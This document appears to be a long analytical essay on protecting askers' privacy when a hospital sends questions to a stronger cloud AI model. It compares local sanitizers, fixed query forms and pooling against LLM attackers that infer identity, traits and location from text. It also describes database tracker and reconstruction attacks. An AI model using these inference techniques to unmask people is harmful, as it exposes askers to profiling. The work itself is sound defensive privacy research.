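Wang, Taft and colleagues also sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. About 60% used paraphrasing, which succeeded 37% of the time. Deleting the revealing words succeeded 63% of the time, making them more general 67%, and making the statement ambiguous 71%. The researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of successes and failures where they could, so these rates are useful only for comparing the strategies. The rate for ambiguity is based on only 14 rewrites.

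Some of the successful rewrites lost the comment's meaning. One participant turned a complaint about never finding a hidden spot downtown into a statement that people on social media know a lot of places, which hid the writer's age but dropped the complaint. Even for rewrites like this, the study's automatic similarity score never fell below 0.8 out of 1. A sanitizer that relied on such a score to check that meaning was preserved could therefore miss a serious change to a question about drug doses.

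### What a faithful paraphrase has to keep

There is a simple argument that rephrasing can't solve the problem. A perfect paraphrase preserves all the content signal by definition, so a better rephraser more reliably passes on the job, the island and the self-doubt. The results for content information in Wang and Luo's experiment fit this argument almost exactly.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to a sanitizer that tries to preserve everything in the text. A sanitizer can leave out much of what the asker wrote and still get them a useful answer. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) makes this distinction and criticizes most existing methods for ignoring the role a personal detail plays in what the writer is trying to communicate. Such methods can remove details that the writer's purpose requires, or leave enough clues for the inference to succeed.

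Because the omissions are deliberate, the sanitizer should check whether an answer to the new question would still help the person who asked the original. If it only compared the two questions, it would mark the third version of the pharmacist's question as a failure for leaving out the island, the night shift and the boss.

A sanitizer can go further and hide the purpose of the question. The system in *Ask Without Telling* sends the cloud model a substitute task that obscures the real one, and the local model uses the guidance it gets back to complete the original. For the pharmacist, the sanitizer could ask how declining kidney function affects the dosing of common anticoagulants, then apply the answer to the boss's proposal. The question would no longer reveal that anyone had suggested skipping the adjustment. But the local model would have to do more of the reasoning, including recognizing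 that the proposal is dangerous.

The sanitizer can leave out only facts that the answer doesn't need. Suppose the island hospital sends its blood samples to the mainland and gets no results until the morning ferry. The pharmacist may then have to choose a dose without a recent measure of kidney function. The sanitizer could write "when kidney results take 12 hours", which hides the island but keeps the clinical problem. The answerer can still infer that the asker probably works somewhere without a night laboratory, but any wording that hid this would also hide the delay, and the answer wouldn't fit the hospital.

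## Can a weaker sanitizer hide the asker from a stronger model?

A hospital that used a company's frontier model to rewrite its questions would reveal to that company the text it wants to protect. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the privacy paradox. It is safer to run a small open model on the hospital's own computers. Duan and colleagues used two such models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which can run on about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. The model that answers the questions may be far larger and have much broader knowledge.

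### The case for pessimism

The argument that a weak sanitizer must fail has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A sanitizer removes only the signals it recognises.
2. A stronger model recognises signals that the sanitizer doesn't.
3. Therefore some signal reaches the answerer.

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a clue that a weaker sanitizer could miss. Someone writes online about walking past to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but a model that can connect it to the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show can infer that the writer lived in Glendale. A sanitizer that can't make that connection has no reason to remove the phrase. Similarly, a strong model might be able to identify the few hospitals that wait for a ferry to get their blood results, and so infer an island from "when kidney results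 take 12 hours".

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The question must also contain a signal that only the stronger model recognises, and a 30-word question may not. The conclusion also doesn't specify how much signal gets through, which could be anything from a faint hint that the asker is under 40 to the asker's full name.

### Hidden from one attacker, visible to the next

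An attacker may not need to be stronger than the sanitizer. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained neural networks to turn tweets into vectors, lists of numbers that a classifier can use to make predictions. One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and another was to predict whether it mentioned another user. During training, an adversary tried to predict the author's race (with dialect as a proxy), gender or age from the same vectors, and the network learned to do its main task while making the adversary fail. This seemed to work, because the adversary's accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance for a trait with two equally common values.

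Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new attacker on the finished vectors. It had the same design as the adversary and learned from the same tweets, but it did better than chance in every case.

| Main task | Trait | New attacker's accuracy with no attempt to hide the trait | New attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
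| Mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training had removed very little information about gender and age, even though the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance. A likely reason is that the network was trained against one particular adversary, while the new attacker was trained on vectors that no longer changed. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, gave the adversary more weight in training and used several at once. These changes helped, but none removed the traits completely.

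A sanitizer that checks its rewrites against a built-in attacker could have the same weakness. The comparison is loose, because these were vectors from small networks, not rewritten questions. The leaks were also small, about 0.2 to 0.3 bits per tweet by the leakage formula, though an answerer that can link many questions might add up the leaks.

Research on concept erasure, which removes a trait such as gender from the vectors inside a language model, helps explain how one attacker can detect a trait that another can't. *LEACE* (2023) defines a trait as guarded if no classifier in a given class can predict it better than by giving the same answer every time. Its method guards against linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a vector by a weight and add up the results.

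Suppose two numbers describe each person, and each number is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The person is newly qualified if the numbers match and experienced if they differ. Both groups average zero on each number, so LEACE removes nothing. But an attacker who multiplies the two numbers gets 1 for every newly qualified person and −1 for every experienced one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives another example, in which a non-linear boundary still separates two groups after LEACE.

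A defense against one type of non-linear classifier doesn't stop the others. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) hid gender reasonably well from the type it was designed for, but other types could still recover it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the general problem largely open. Even the guarantee against linear classifiers covers only their average prediction error, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank people by the trait better than chance. A frontier model doesn't belong to any of these simple classes, so none of the guarantees would apply to it.

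### Attackers that improve after the text is sent

A sanitizer has to remove identifying signal before the question leaves the hospital, because the answering model's owner may store the text and a stronger model may read it later. If that model builds a profile of the asker, the profile can affect only later answers, so the risk is greatest for people who keep asking questions.

Attackers can improve quickly. On the same Reddit comments, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named 17% of the usernames and Claude Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, named 31%. The comparison slightly favours Fable 5.2 because each model ran at its default reasoning effort, high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Opus 5.5. But effort probably explains little of the gap. In a separate test on accounts at least slightly familiar to Opus 5.5, raising its effort from medium to high increased its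 accuracy only from 55.5% to 56.0%.

The same model can also do better if it reasons for longer. Desai and colleagues varied the reasoning effort on 442 comments from 216 accounts. On accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest, and from 8.4% to 44.2% in a paired comparison. There were only 19 such accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Most of the gain came at the highest setting, so testing a sanitizer only at lower settings could miss it. On accounts it rated as very familiar, Fable 5.2 was right about 90% of the time at every setting.

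The attacker can usually do more reasoning than the sanitizer. The small model from *GRASP* takes 13.8 seconds for one full round of checking and rewriting, and the asker has to wait for it. An attacker with a stored question can run for as long as its owner will pay.

These results strongly support the premise that stronger models recognise more. But the comments were in their original wording, so the results don't show that a stronger model recovers more from sanitized text. Desai and colleagues' rewriting test weakly suggests that it may not. Opus 5.5 was better than Gemini 4 Argon at naming Reddit users from their original comments, but it kept 62% of its accuracy after the comments were rewritten, while Argon kept 69%. This is weak evidence because the two models are close in ability, and neither resembles a small model on a hospital computer.

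### Destroying a signal without recognising it

The other premise, that a sanitizer removes only what it recognises, is easier to challenge. A typist who copies out a handwritten letter removes every clue in the handwriting, including those only a forensic expert would notice, without having to know what the clues are, because no handwriting reaches the copy. By the data processing inequality, even the best expert can't recover from the copy what the typist didn't pass on.

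Whether the premise holds for a sanitizer depends on what it does by default with the parts of a question it doesn't understand. The table compares editing the question, rebuilding it from a short list of facts, and replacing it with one from a fixed set.

| Method | What the pharmacist's question might become | What happens to a signal the sanitizer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | "I'm a night pharmacist at a hospital. My manager says we can skip kidney dosing of blood thinners for over-80s. Am I wrong to push back?" | It stays in the text |
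| Rebuilding from facts | "Is it safe to omit kidney-based dose adjustment of anticoagulants in patients over 80?" | It disappears unless one of the listed facts contains it |
| Choosing a fixed question | "Which anticoagulants need a lower dose in patients with poor kidney function?" | It disappears unless it affects which question the sanitizer chooses |

When a sanitizer edits a question, every signal it overlooks stays in the text and is available to a stronger model, so the pessimistic argument applies fully to editing. In the example, the sanitizer removed "only" and "wee island" but left "night" and the self-doubt of the last sentence, which it didn't identify as revealing.

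To rebuild a question, the sanitizer first fills in a short list of details, such as the type of drug, the patients' age, the proposed change and what the asker wants to know. A separate model then writes a new question from the list without seeing the original, because it might otherwise copy the original's phrasing. This removes the asker's dialect, punctuation and sentence order, along with every detail that isn't on the list. The list should use standard terms in a fixed order, because the asker's own words can carry their style into the new question.

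The answerer's strength makes no difference for anything left off the list, but a strong model may infer more than the sanitizer predicts from the facts on it, such as the 12-hour wait for blood results. A person can check four short facts for this problem much more easily than a paragraph of prose.

When the sanitizer can only choose from a fixed set of questions that someone else wrote in advance, the size of the set limits how much can leak. If the set contains 1,000 questions and the sanitizer also removes the context signal, each question leaks at most about 10 bits, however strong the answerer is. This limit holds for any sanitizer. A weak one may choose an unsuitable question and spoil the answer, but it can't leak more than the limit.

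This is the only method whose maximum leak doesn't depend on how much stronger the model is than the sanitizer. Some information can still leak, though. In a hospital with 500 staff, 10 bits could be enough to single out one person if each person tended to ask a different question.

### Editing with an attacker's help

A fixed set of questions can't cover everything people want to ask, so it matters how well editing can work. Staab and colleagues developed adversarial anonymization, in which an editing model and an attacking model take turns. The attacker looks for eight attributes, including age, occupation, location and income, and the editor uses the attacker's reasoning to decide what to change.

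One test used comments from 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the editor, the attacker that guided the editing and the final attacker used to measure the result. The final attacker inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure, a commercial tool, had masked names, places and similar details. It inferred 45.3% after three rounds of guided editing and 41.6% after five.

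Guidance from the attacker's inferences helped GPT-4 a lot. Without it, GPT-4 did worse after five rounds of editing the comments than it did after two rounds with it. GPT-4 therefore missed signals as an editor that it could find as an attacker. The signals a sanitizer finds depend partly on how it searches, so a small model that searches carefully may narrow the gap with a larger one.

Some of the remaining 41.6% is probably lucky guessing rather than leakage. For location, the editing worked best on the most identifying details. After three rounds, GPT-4 could infer only 1.3% of cities, compared with 24.6% after Azure's masking, but it could still infer 46.1% of countries.

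In this experiment the sanitizer and the attacker were equally strong. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is limited by how strong the guiding attacker is. They also found that weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, clearly underestimated the leakage when used as the final attacker. GPT-4 overestimated the protection from its own edits in the last round by about 4 percentage points compared with Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus. As in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, a different attacker found signals that the original one had missed.

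### Small sanitizers against large attackers

Later studies used small models to do the editing. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, had GPT-4o anonymize synthetic comments and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the results. The small model learned to edit a text, attack it and judge how much of the meaning survived. *GRASP* starts from the same training examples, then rewards the small model for rewrites that leave its own attacker unsure. Shao and Pu (2025), in *AgentStealth*, also trained a small local model on its own attacks, and report 12.3% better anonymization than earlier methods.

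Duan and colleagues used small models without further training. They added an arbitrator, a step in which the model checks whether each suspected leak is real before it edits anything.

| Study | Sanitizer | Final attacker | Attributes inferred before | Attributes inferred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 86.7% | 41.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | 62.5% | 26.3% |
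| Kim and colleagues, harder texts | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | 84.6% | 50.5% |
| Duan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.4% | 21.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.4% | 20.9% |
| *GRASP* | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-5 | 62.0% | 19.5% |
| *GRASP*, harder texts | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-5 | 78.1% | 33.2% |

The studies used different texts and attackers, so a lower figure in one doesn't mean a better sanitizer. But Duan and colleagues' two results are directly comparable, and they are the best evidence on whether a weaker sanitizer can work against a stronger model. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, about 85 times as many as the small Llama model, yet it inferred only slightly more attributes from Llama's edits than from its own. On a second set of texts, in which people disclosed health conditions, it inferred fewer from Llama's edits (11.4%) than from its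 own (14.3%).

The small model's weakness mostly made the text less useful. Without the arbitrator, Llama's edits of the first set leaked slightly less (19.5%), but their usefulness score fell from 0.88 to 0.73, on a scale where the original text scores 1. Llama had mistaken harmless details for leaks and removed them. The first premise can also fail this way, because a sanitizer that deletes too much may remove real signals by accident. When Duan and colleagues retested Kim and colleagues' method, it scored only 0.46 for usefulness. *GRASP*'s most private rewrites of the main texts scored 0.42 out of 1 for preserved meaning. Some of the protection in the table therefore comes from lost content.

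In an example from Kim and colleagues, the aim was to hide that a software developer had written the comment "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" Azure masked nothing. Some language models changed "faulty code" to "glitches", which still suggests technical work. The trained small model wrote "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which hides the writer's job but also removes the joke.

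*GRASP* also provides the clearest evidence for the pessimistic argument. In one version of the training, the small model lost reward only when its own attacker guessed an attribute correctly, so it learned to keep the revealing detail and reword it just enough to mislead that attacker. GLM-5 could still infer the attribute in many of these cases. On the harder texts it inferred 43.0% of the attributes, compared with 37.7% when the training penalised every confident guess, right or wrong. The stricter rule pushed the small model to delete the detail, so a stronger attacker could not use it.

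Most clues in the harder texts come from context rather than explicit statements, and the small sanitizers leave more of those clues in. Sanitizers also become less effective below a certain size. Kim and colleagues found that models with 3 or 4 billion parameters stopped improving after fewer rounds than models with 8 billion, and that models with about 1 billion were even less effective.

These tests probably overstate how well the sanitizers work, because the attackers didn't adapt to the rewriting. After *GRASP*'s most private edits of the main texts, GLM-5 gave the right gender only 25% of the time, while a coin toss would have been right about half the time. It must have declined to guess or been misled, and an attacker trained on such rewrites could do better. The attackers are also weaker than Fable 5.2, and the tests covered only eight attributes, which didn't include self-doubt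 or a dispute with a manager.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would vary the strength of the sanitizer and the attacker separately. Researchers could ask a few thousand volunteers for questions they want answered, and record each person's name, job, confidence and other traits that a manipulator might use. They would need several questions from each person to test whether the attacker can link them. Sanitizers ranging from a 1-billion-parameter model to a frontier model would then process every question in three separate ways, by editing it, rebuilding it from facts, and matching it to a fixed set of questions.

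Attackers of different strengths would try to infer the names and traits and link the questions. Each attacker would need unlimited time to reason and an adaptive version trained on thousands of other sanitized questions. The researchers would measure leakage against what the attacker could guess unaided. They would also have people rate the answers, and would compare sanitizers only at equal usefulness, because any sanitizer can prevent leaks by deleting nearly everything.

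The most informative experiment would compare a small sanitizer with a frontier sanitizer against the same frontier attacker. Some leakage is unavoidable because the answer depends on certain facts, and the frontier sanitizer's result would give a rough estimate of that leakage. Any extra leakage from the small sanitizer would be due to its weakness. Duan and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design and found less than half a percentage point of extra leakage, but their attacker didn't adapt and their main texts were synthetic conversations.

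The researchers should also keep the sanitized questions and repeat the attack whenever a stronger model comes out. If the small editor's extra leakage stayed near zero, a hospital could safely use an editor weaker than the answerer. If it grew with each new model while the leakage from rebuilt questions did not, the pessimistic argument would hold for editing, and the hospital should rebuild its questions or choose from a fixed set.

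## Fixed question templates and query forms

A template restricts a question before anyone writes it. The asker can only choose from listed options or fill in restricted fields, and the software sends nothing else. A low-bandwidth oracle restricts answers in the same way, since it can only choose from a list that people have judged safe.

Templates vary in how much freedom they give the user. In a closed form, every field is a list of choices. A form with typed fields also accepts values such as a patient's exact age or the name of a drug. A form with a free-text box, such as one labeled "other details", accepts ordinary prose.

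A closed form removes style signal, because two people who choose the same options send the same message. A model that has read all of the pharmacist's posts can't match their style to the message, which contains none of the pharmacist's own spelling, punctuation or phrasing. A closed form also limits content signal, because the asker can't mention anything that isn't on the lists.

### Twelve bits

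Suppose the pharmacist's form has four lists: 16 drug classes, 4 age bands, 4 bands of kidney function and 16 types of question. The pharmacist might choose "direct oral anticoagulants", "over 80", "moderately reduced" and "Can the dose adjustment be omitted?" The form has no field for the island, the night shift, the boss or the self-doubt. It allows 16 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 4,096 different messages, or 12 bits.

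If 100,000 clinicians share the form and are equally likely to have sent a message, an answerer that hasn't read the message has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the sender. Reading one of $M$ possible messages can raise the average success rate at most $M$-fold. This form allows 4,096 messages, so the limit is about 4.1%, however capable the answerer is. Small additions to the form soon raise that limit to 100%.

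| What the answerer receives | Possible messages | Bits | Limit on average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One closed form | 4,096 | 12 | 4.1% |
| One closed form and the hour it arrived | 98,304 | 16.6 | 98.3% |
| One form with exact age (18 to 105) and kidney function (1 to 150) in place of the bands | 3.4 million | 21.7 | None |
| Two closed forms that it can link | 16.8 million | 24 | None |
| One closed form and five words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 4.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 62 | None |

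"None" means the calculation gives more than 100%, so it rules nothing out. Two linked forms give this result even when they are nearly identical. There are 36 ways to change one field of a completed form, so a form followed by a version with one change makes 147,456 possible pairs, more than the number of clinicians.

Free-text fields can also reintroduce signs of a user's writing style. *Long-Term Patterns of Online Evidence Retrieval Use in General Practice* describes a search form on which doctors chose a type of question and typed keywords under "disease", "drug", "symptoms" or "other". The most common entries included "lump", "lumps" and the truncated "hematur". Searches by someone who always shortens words the same way would be easier to link. A list of standard terms prevents this, provided the software sends the selected term and not what the doctor typed to find it.

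### How far below the limit a form may fall

The 4.1% is a maximum, and actual leakage may be far lower. If every clinician is equally likely to submit each of the 4,096 forms, a message reveals nothing about who sent it, and the chance of a correct guess stays at 1 in 100,000. The chance reaches 4.1% only if each form has at least one clinician who always sends it.

A more plausible case lies in between. Suppose the clinicians belong to 16 specialties that are identical except that each asks only about its own drug class. The drug class then reveals the specialty, and the other three fields reveal nothing. The answerer's chance of identifying the clinician rises 16-fold, to 0.016%, and the form leaks 4 bits of a possible 12.

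*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) shows how loose such limits can be. For a system made of ten identical parts, the actual leakage was 0.13 bits, while a standard limit that ignores how likely each secret was beforehand gave 4.11 bits. A hospital that wants to estimate its actual leakage, not just an upper limit, needs data on who sends which forms.

The ceiling also applies to traits, but it is much less useful for them than for names. If 30% of the form's users are newly qualified, the answerer would be right 30% of the time by guessing that every user is, and multiplying 30% by 4,096 gives a ceiling far above 100%, which is no limit. The form protects a common trait only if it has no field for the trait and people with the trait choose much the same options as everyone else. If newly qualified staff pick "What is the usual dose?" far more often than their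 seniors, choosing that option is some evidence that a user is newly qualified.

### From a full text to five keywords

The closest available test uses research papers, though experiments on forms sent to frontier models would be the best evidence. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 just five keywords describing the topic of each of 34 recent papers, and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem, rather than the paper's authors. At least one of the two was a co-author for 12% of the papers. The figure was 53% when the model answered the same question from the title and abstract, and 76% when it read the full text and had to name the authors.

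The fall from 53% to 12% suggests that much of the identifying signal lies in the details of a problem, which a short form leaves out. This evidence is rough, because 12% is only four of the 34 papers and the full-text test used a different question. Authors are also an imperfect stand-in for askers. Researchers publish under their own names and a paper usually has several authors, so a correct guess is easier than it would be for a lone pharmacist. But the model had no list of clinicians to choose from and made only two guesses, which made the task harder.

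Another result in the same study hints that standardized wording reveals little. Desai and colleagues sorted the reasons that Claude Fable 5.2 gave for its guesses about 5,000 of the ICML reviews. The model was right less often when it cited the review's structure, such as its ratings or the stock wording of the review form, than when it cited technical reasoning or references to earlier work. This is only a correlation, and the model may have cited structure when it had no better evidence.

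### What still gets through

The 4.1% limit is an average, so it doesn't protect someone who sends a rare combination. Suppose only three specialists in the country ask about a certain drug class for children with severe kidney disease. An answerer that receives this combination has a one-in-three chance of guessing the sender.

Real questions include many rare types. *Role of professional networks on social media in addressing clinical questions* sorts 204 questions that general practitioners posted to an online group into 42 types. Fourteen types covered 81% of the questions, and the other 28 types covered the remaining 39 questions. If these doctors used a form with the same 42 types, most would share a type with many others, but a few would be easier to identify because almost no one else chose theirs.

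Unusual values make the problem worse when fields accept numbers. In *PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a local model treated simulated cases built from emergency department records and consulted remote models. An attacker extracted clinical facts such as age, sex, vital signs and complaint from the messages and searched for matches among 205,504 patients. With one local model and no privacy training, these facts narrowed the search to ten patients or fewer in 74% of cases. When the attacker linked each patient's visits, it could narrow the search this far for at least 91% of patients.

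The attacker had access to the full patient registry, which an answerer normally wouldn't have. But the facts it used would fit into typed fields, so a form would not have removed them. Identifying the patient can also expose the asker, because few people treat any one patient on a given night. After training that penalized identifying disclosures, the same local model left no patient this exposed and was more accurate. So the remote models probably didn't need all those details, although the training also taught the local model the tasks themselves.

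Databases that answer only restricted queries have a similar problem, because individually harmless queries can reveal private information when combined. The restrictions protect the people described in the data, not the person asking. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) describes systems that refuse a query if it and earlier queries would together isolate too few people. Users can get around this by colluding, or by using a tracker, a sequence of permitted queries whose answers together expose a small group or one person. *QuerySnout* (2022) recounts a 2003 proof that someone with enough aggregate statistics can reconstruct much of the underlying database.

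A form could apply the refusal rule by holding back any combination that fewer than, say, 50 people have recently sent. This would keep the three specialists from being identified, but they would get no answer. Merging rare options is less drastic. For children, for example, the form could offer two bands of kidney function instead of four. Either way, someone has to count how often people use each combination, and the answerer should not see those counts.

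The order and timing of forms can reveal more than their contents. Clinicians often revise a search. *Translating Clinical Questions by Physicians Into Searchable Queries* reports that 31% of 695 structured queries belonged to groups of related queries, with an average of 2.1 attempts per group. If the answerer can link these attempts, the 12-bit limit fails even for a single clinical problem. The software should therefore let people revise the form locally and send only the final version. Hiding the hour a form arrives requires a delay, which is hard to accept when a patient is waiting.

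Finally, the act of asking reveals information about the asker. If "How do I object to an unsafe instruction?" is one of the 16 question types, selecting it suggests a dispute at work, whatever the other fields contain. Even a routine form shows that someone was unsure about something.

With a small closed form, the hospital could stop all these leaks by submitting all 4,096 combinations in advance, storing the answers and letting staff look them up locally. The answerer would never learn which answer anyone read, when they read it or whether anyone had a question. The hospital would need to update the answers regularly, and the answerer could still slant them to influence clinicians in general, but it could not aim one at the pharmacist. Submitting every possible question isn't feasible with free text, but storing earlier advice still helps. PrivMeSA's local store of lessons from past consultations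 reduced messages to the remote models by 15%, with equal or higher accuracy.

### Who writes the form

The figure of 100,000 possible askers holds only if every hospital uses the same form. If the island hospital writes its own form and has 500 staff, the anonymity set shrinks to 500, and 4,096 possible messages are enough to give each person several unique messages. An option such as "no blood results until the morning ferry" would reveal the island whenever the answerer saw the form, even if the asker chose a different option.

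Local forms are still a natural way to start. For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,742 questions from 222 staff at one South Korean university hospital, including doctors, nurses and insurance claim reviewers. They merged differently worded versions of the same question into 230 templates for querying patient records. Most have typed slots, such as a drug name, patient number or time period. The templates reflect the work of that hospital's staff, and a form built the same way elsewhere could look recognizably different.

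A form also suits the people who wrote it better than other users. *Information resource preferences by general pediatricians in office settings* found that pediatricians had two types of question with no explicit match in a classification based on other primary care doctors' questions. A national body could write one form for everybody, but it would have to cover the needs of small groups without giving any group an option that only its members use.

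The labels may also need protection. *MaskSQL* (2025) replaces sensitive table names, column names and values with abstract symbols before asking a remote model to write a database query. A hospital could do the same with ward names and local codes, but it can't mask the drug, because the answer depends on it.

Hospitals already use query forms, some of which send more information than they need to. The standards body HL7 (2019) describes an infobutton as a link inside an electronic health record that anticipates questions from the clinical context and points to resources that may answer them. It meets a need, as *Usability and Acceptance of the Librarian Infobutton Tailoring Environment* reports that over 60% of clinicians' questions go unanswered. The infobutton saves typing by filling in the query from whatever the clinician has open.

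EBSCO's *HL7 Specification* lists what such a query to its medical databases can contain, including a topic or its standard code, the patient's sex, and the patient's age as a number. EBSCO converts the age into one of nine groups. If the sender converted it first, the search results would be the same and EBSCO would learn less about the patient. The service also identifies the institution by its network address, or by a customer number if several institutions share an address. An AI connected in the same way would receive this context signal with every query, though EBSCO's databases are not AI systems and there is no reason to expect them to manipulate anyone.

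The infobutton service used in *A Clinical Decision Support System (KNOWBED) to Integrate Scientific Knowledge* takes information about the patient, the user, the clinical setting and the current task. This makes its suggestions more relevant, but a form meant to hide who is asking has to leave out details about the user and usually the setting.

### Questions that no form can express

Limiting a form to 4,096 possible messages limits what it can leak, but it also means users can ask only 4,096 different questions. In the pharmacist's case, the boss wants to skip the adjustment for everyone over 80, whatever their kidney function, but the form requires a single kidney-function band. The software could always submit all four bands together, which would cover the whole group and reduce the number of possible submissions to 1,024. But the pharmacist still couldn't use the form to say that this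 is a manager's proposal, or that the hospital has no recent blood results.

Medical researchers have long tried to fit doctors' questions into a limited number of forms. Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (2000), in *A taxonomy of generic clinical questions*, sorted 1,396 questions from primary care doctors into 64 generic types, such as "What is the drug of choice for condition x?" Only eight questions fitted none of the specific types, but when 11 people independently sorted the same 100 questions, they agreed just 55% of the time.

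Some types also combined questions that need somewhat different answers. For example, "What is the cause of symptom x?" shares a type with "Could symptom x be condition y?" Separating such variants would produce 175 types. Broader categories were easier to apply. Agreement rose from 0.53 with all 64 types to 0.62 with 26 categories and 0.70 with five, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *What are the primary care physicians and cardiologists talking about?* uses only the 26 categories, partly for this reason. Using fewer categories also leaks less identifying signal, but the answerer learns less about the problem.

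A better-known format is PICO, which breaks a clinical question into the patient or problem, the intervention, a comparison and the outcome. In *PICO as a Knowledge Representation for Clinical Questions*, Huang, Lin and Demner-Fushman tried to fit 59 doctors' questions into this format, and only two filled all four parts. A form that lists low magnesium as the problem and leaves the intervention blank could mean either "How do I treat this?" or "What causes this?" Letting one form stand for several questions helps privacy, but the AI may answer the wrong one. Adding a field for the type of question solves this case.

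Other gaps in PICO are harder to close. It cannot express doubt about the link between its own parts, as in one doctor's question about whether certain antidepressants cause suicidal behaviour or whether people already at risk are simply more likely to take them. It also has no place for changes over time or for parts of the body. *Analysis of queries sent to PubMed at the point of care* adds prognosis, the causes of disease and economic consequences to the subjects that fit poorly, and describes making a version of PICO for every kind of question as impractical.

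Designers can add a field for each missing distinction, but every field multiplies the number of possible messages, and that variety can help attackers. When users could write more varied queries, *QueryCheetah* (2024), an automated search for attacks on restricted databases, found clearly better attacks on one dataset and slightly better ones on two others.

A closed form can't express a question its designers didn't anticipate, such as one about a drug approved last week. It also can't handle "What have I missed?", because the answer depends on the description that comes before the question. Requests for advice about a particular boss, comments on a draft letter or help with most personal problems depend on details in the same way. Forms may also suit professionals better than the public. *Analysis of clinical uncertainties by health professionals and patients* found that raters often disagreed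 about which PICO elements patients' own questions contained.

People readily use a free-text field if a form provides one. In the search form for general practitioners, they filled in the "other" field in 19% of searches. In a sanitizer, such a field defeats much of the purpose because it sends the asker's own words straight to the answerer. It would be safer to have a model rephrase questions that don't fit the form, although this gives weaker protection than the form does.

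### Browsing a library or letting a model choose

A hospital can put its approved questions in a searchable library, or let the pharmacist write freely and have a local model choose the nearest form. Either way, the answerer receives one of the same 4,096 messages, so the same limit applies.

With a library, no model needs to read the pharmacist's original message, but finding the right entry takes effort. Ely and colleagues' result also suggests that two people with the same question will often choose different entries. If each person chooses consistently, an answerer could use those choices to link that person's questions.

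A model that chooses the form is easier to use, and it treats identical questions identically. But the writer's style can still affect its choice, for example if dialect makes it misread the pharmacist's question in a predictable way. A rigged model would be much worse. In a hospital with 500 staff, it could secretly assign several forms to each person and reveal the sender every time. The 12-bit limit holds in both cases, but 12 bits are enough to identify one person among 500.

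The more common risk is a wrong match. *KU-DMIS at EHRSQL 2024* (2024) converts free-form clinical questions into templates before querying patient records, and it did poorly on questions that differed from its predefined templates. *PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) used a model to translate questions into formal database queries, aiming for a correct query that needed as little privacy noise as possible. It found the best query in 75.3% of cases. Choosing from a short list of forms should be easier than writing a query, but if the model matched the pharmacist's message to "What is the usual dose with normal kidney function?", an accurate answer could still harm a patient.

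The pharmacist can catch such a mistake if the software shows the completed form before sending it. PIMENTO allows a similar check, since its model translates written privacy policies into explicit rules that people can inspect before the system applies them. The local model could suggest three forms, so the pharmacist searches less but still makes the final choice. The list also needs a "none of these" option that sends nothing, because a pharmacist who has to accept the nearest form may get a confident answer to a question they didn't ask.

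## Pooling questions from many askers

Pooling means sending many people's questions through a common channel so that the answerer can't tell who asked which. This can hide who asked a question even when the question fits no form. The table shows four ways a hospital could pool questions.

| Form of pooling | What the hospital does | What the answerer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account | Forwards every question immediately under one login | Each question as the sanitizer left it, and the time it arrived |
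| Shuffled batches | Waits for 100 questions, then sends them in random order | The same texts, without their order or exact times |
| Merging | Combines similar questions into one and gives everyone the same answer | One text that stands for several people |
| Decoys | Sends invented questions along with the real ones | A mixture of real and invented texts |

Merging is the only form of pooling that changes the text of a real question. The other forms help only if the answerer can't recognize the asker from the text, so they work best on questions that a sanitizer has already stripped of identifying signal.

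### Mixes, Crowds and k-anonymity

Shuffling messages in batches dates back to the mix, a type of email relay. Chaum proposed it in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (1981) to hide who writes to whom on a network that others can watch. The sender encrypts a message in layers, one for each mix on its route. Each mix collects a batch of messages, removes its own layer from each and sends them on in a different order, so an observer can't match the messages going in with those coming out. Kapadia (2009), in lecture slides of the same title, notes that each mix can identify only its neighbors in the chain, and that one honest mix is enough to keep the sender anonymous.

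A shared account is closer to the system that Reiter and Rubin designed for web browsing in *Crowds* (1998). A member's computer passes each request to a randomly chosen member's computer, which either submits it to the website or passes it to another at random. If each recipient passes it on three times in four, a request goes through four members on average. The website sees only the last of them, and any member is equally likely to have made the request. Even colluding members can't tell whether the person who passed them a request wrote it or just forwarded it.

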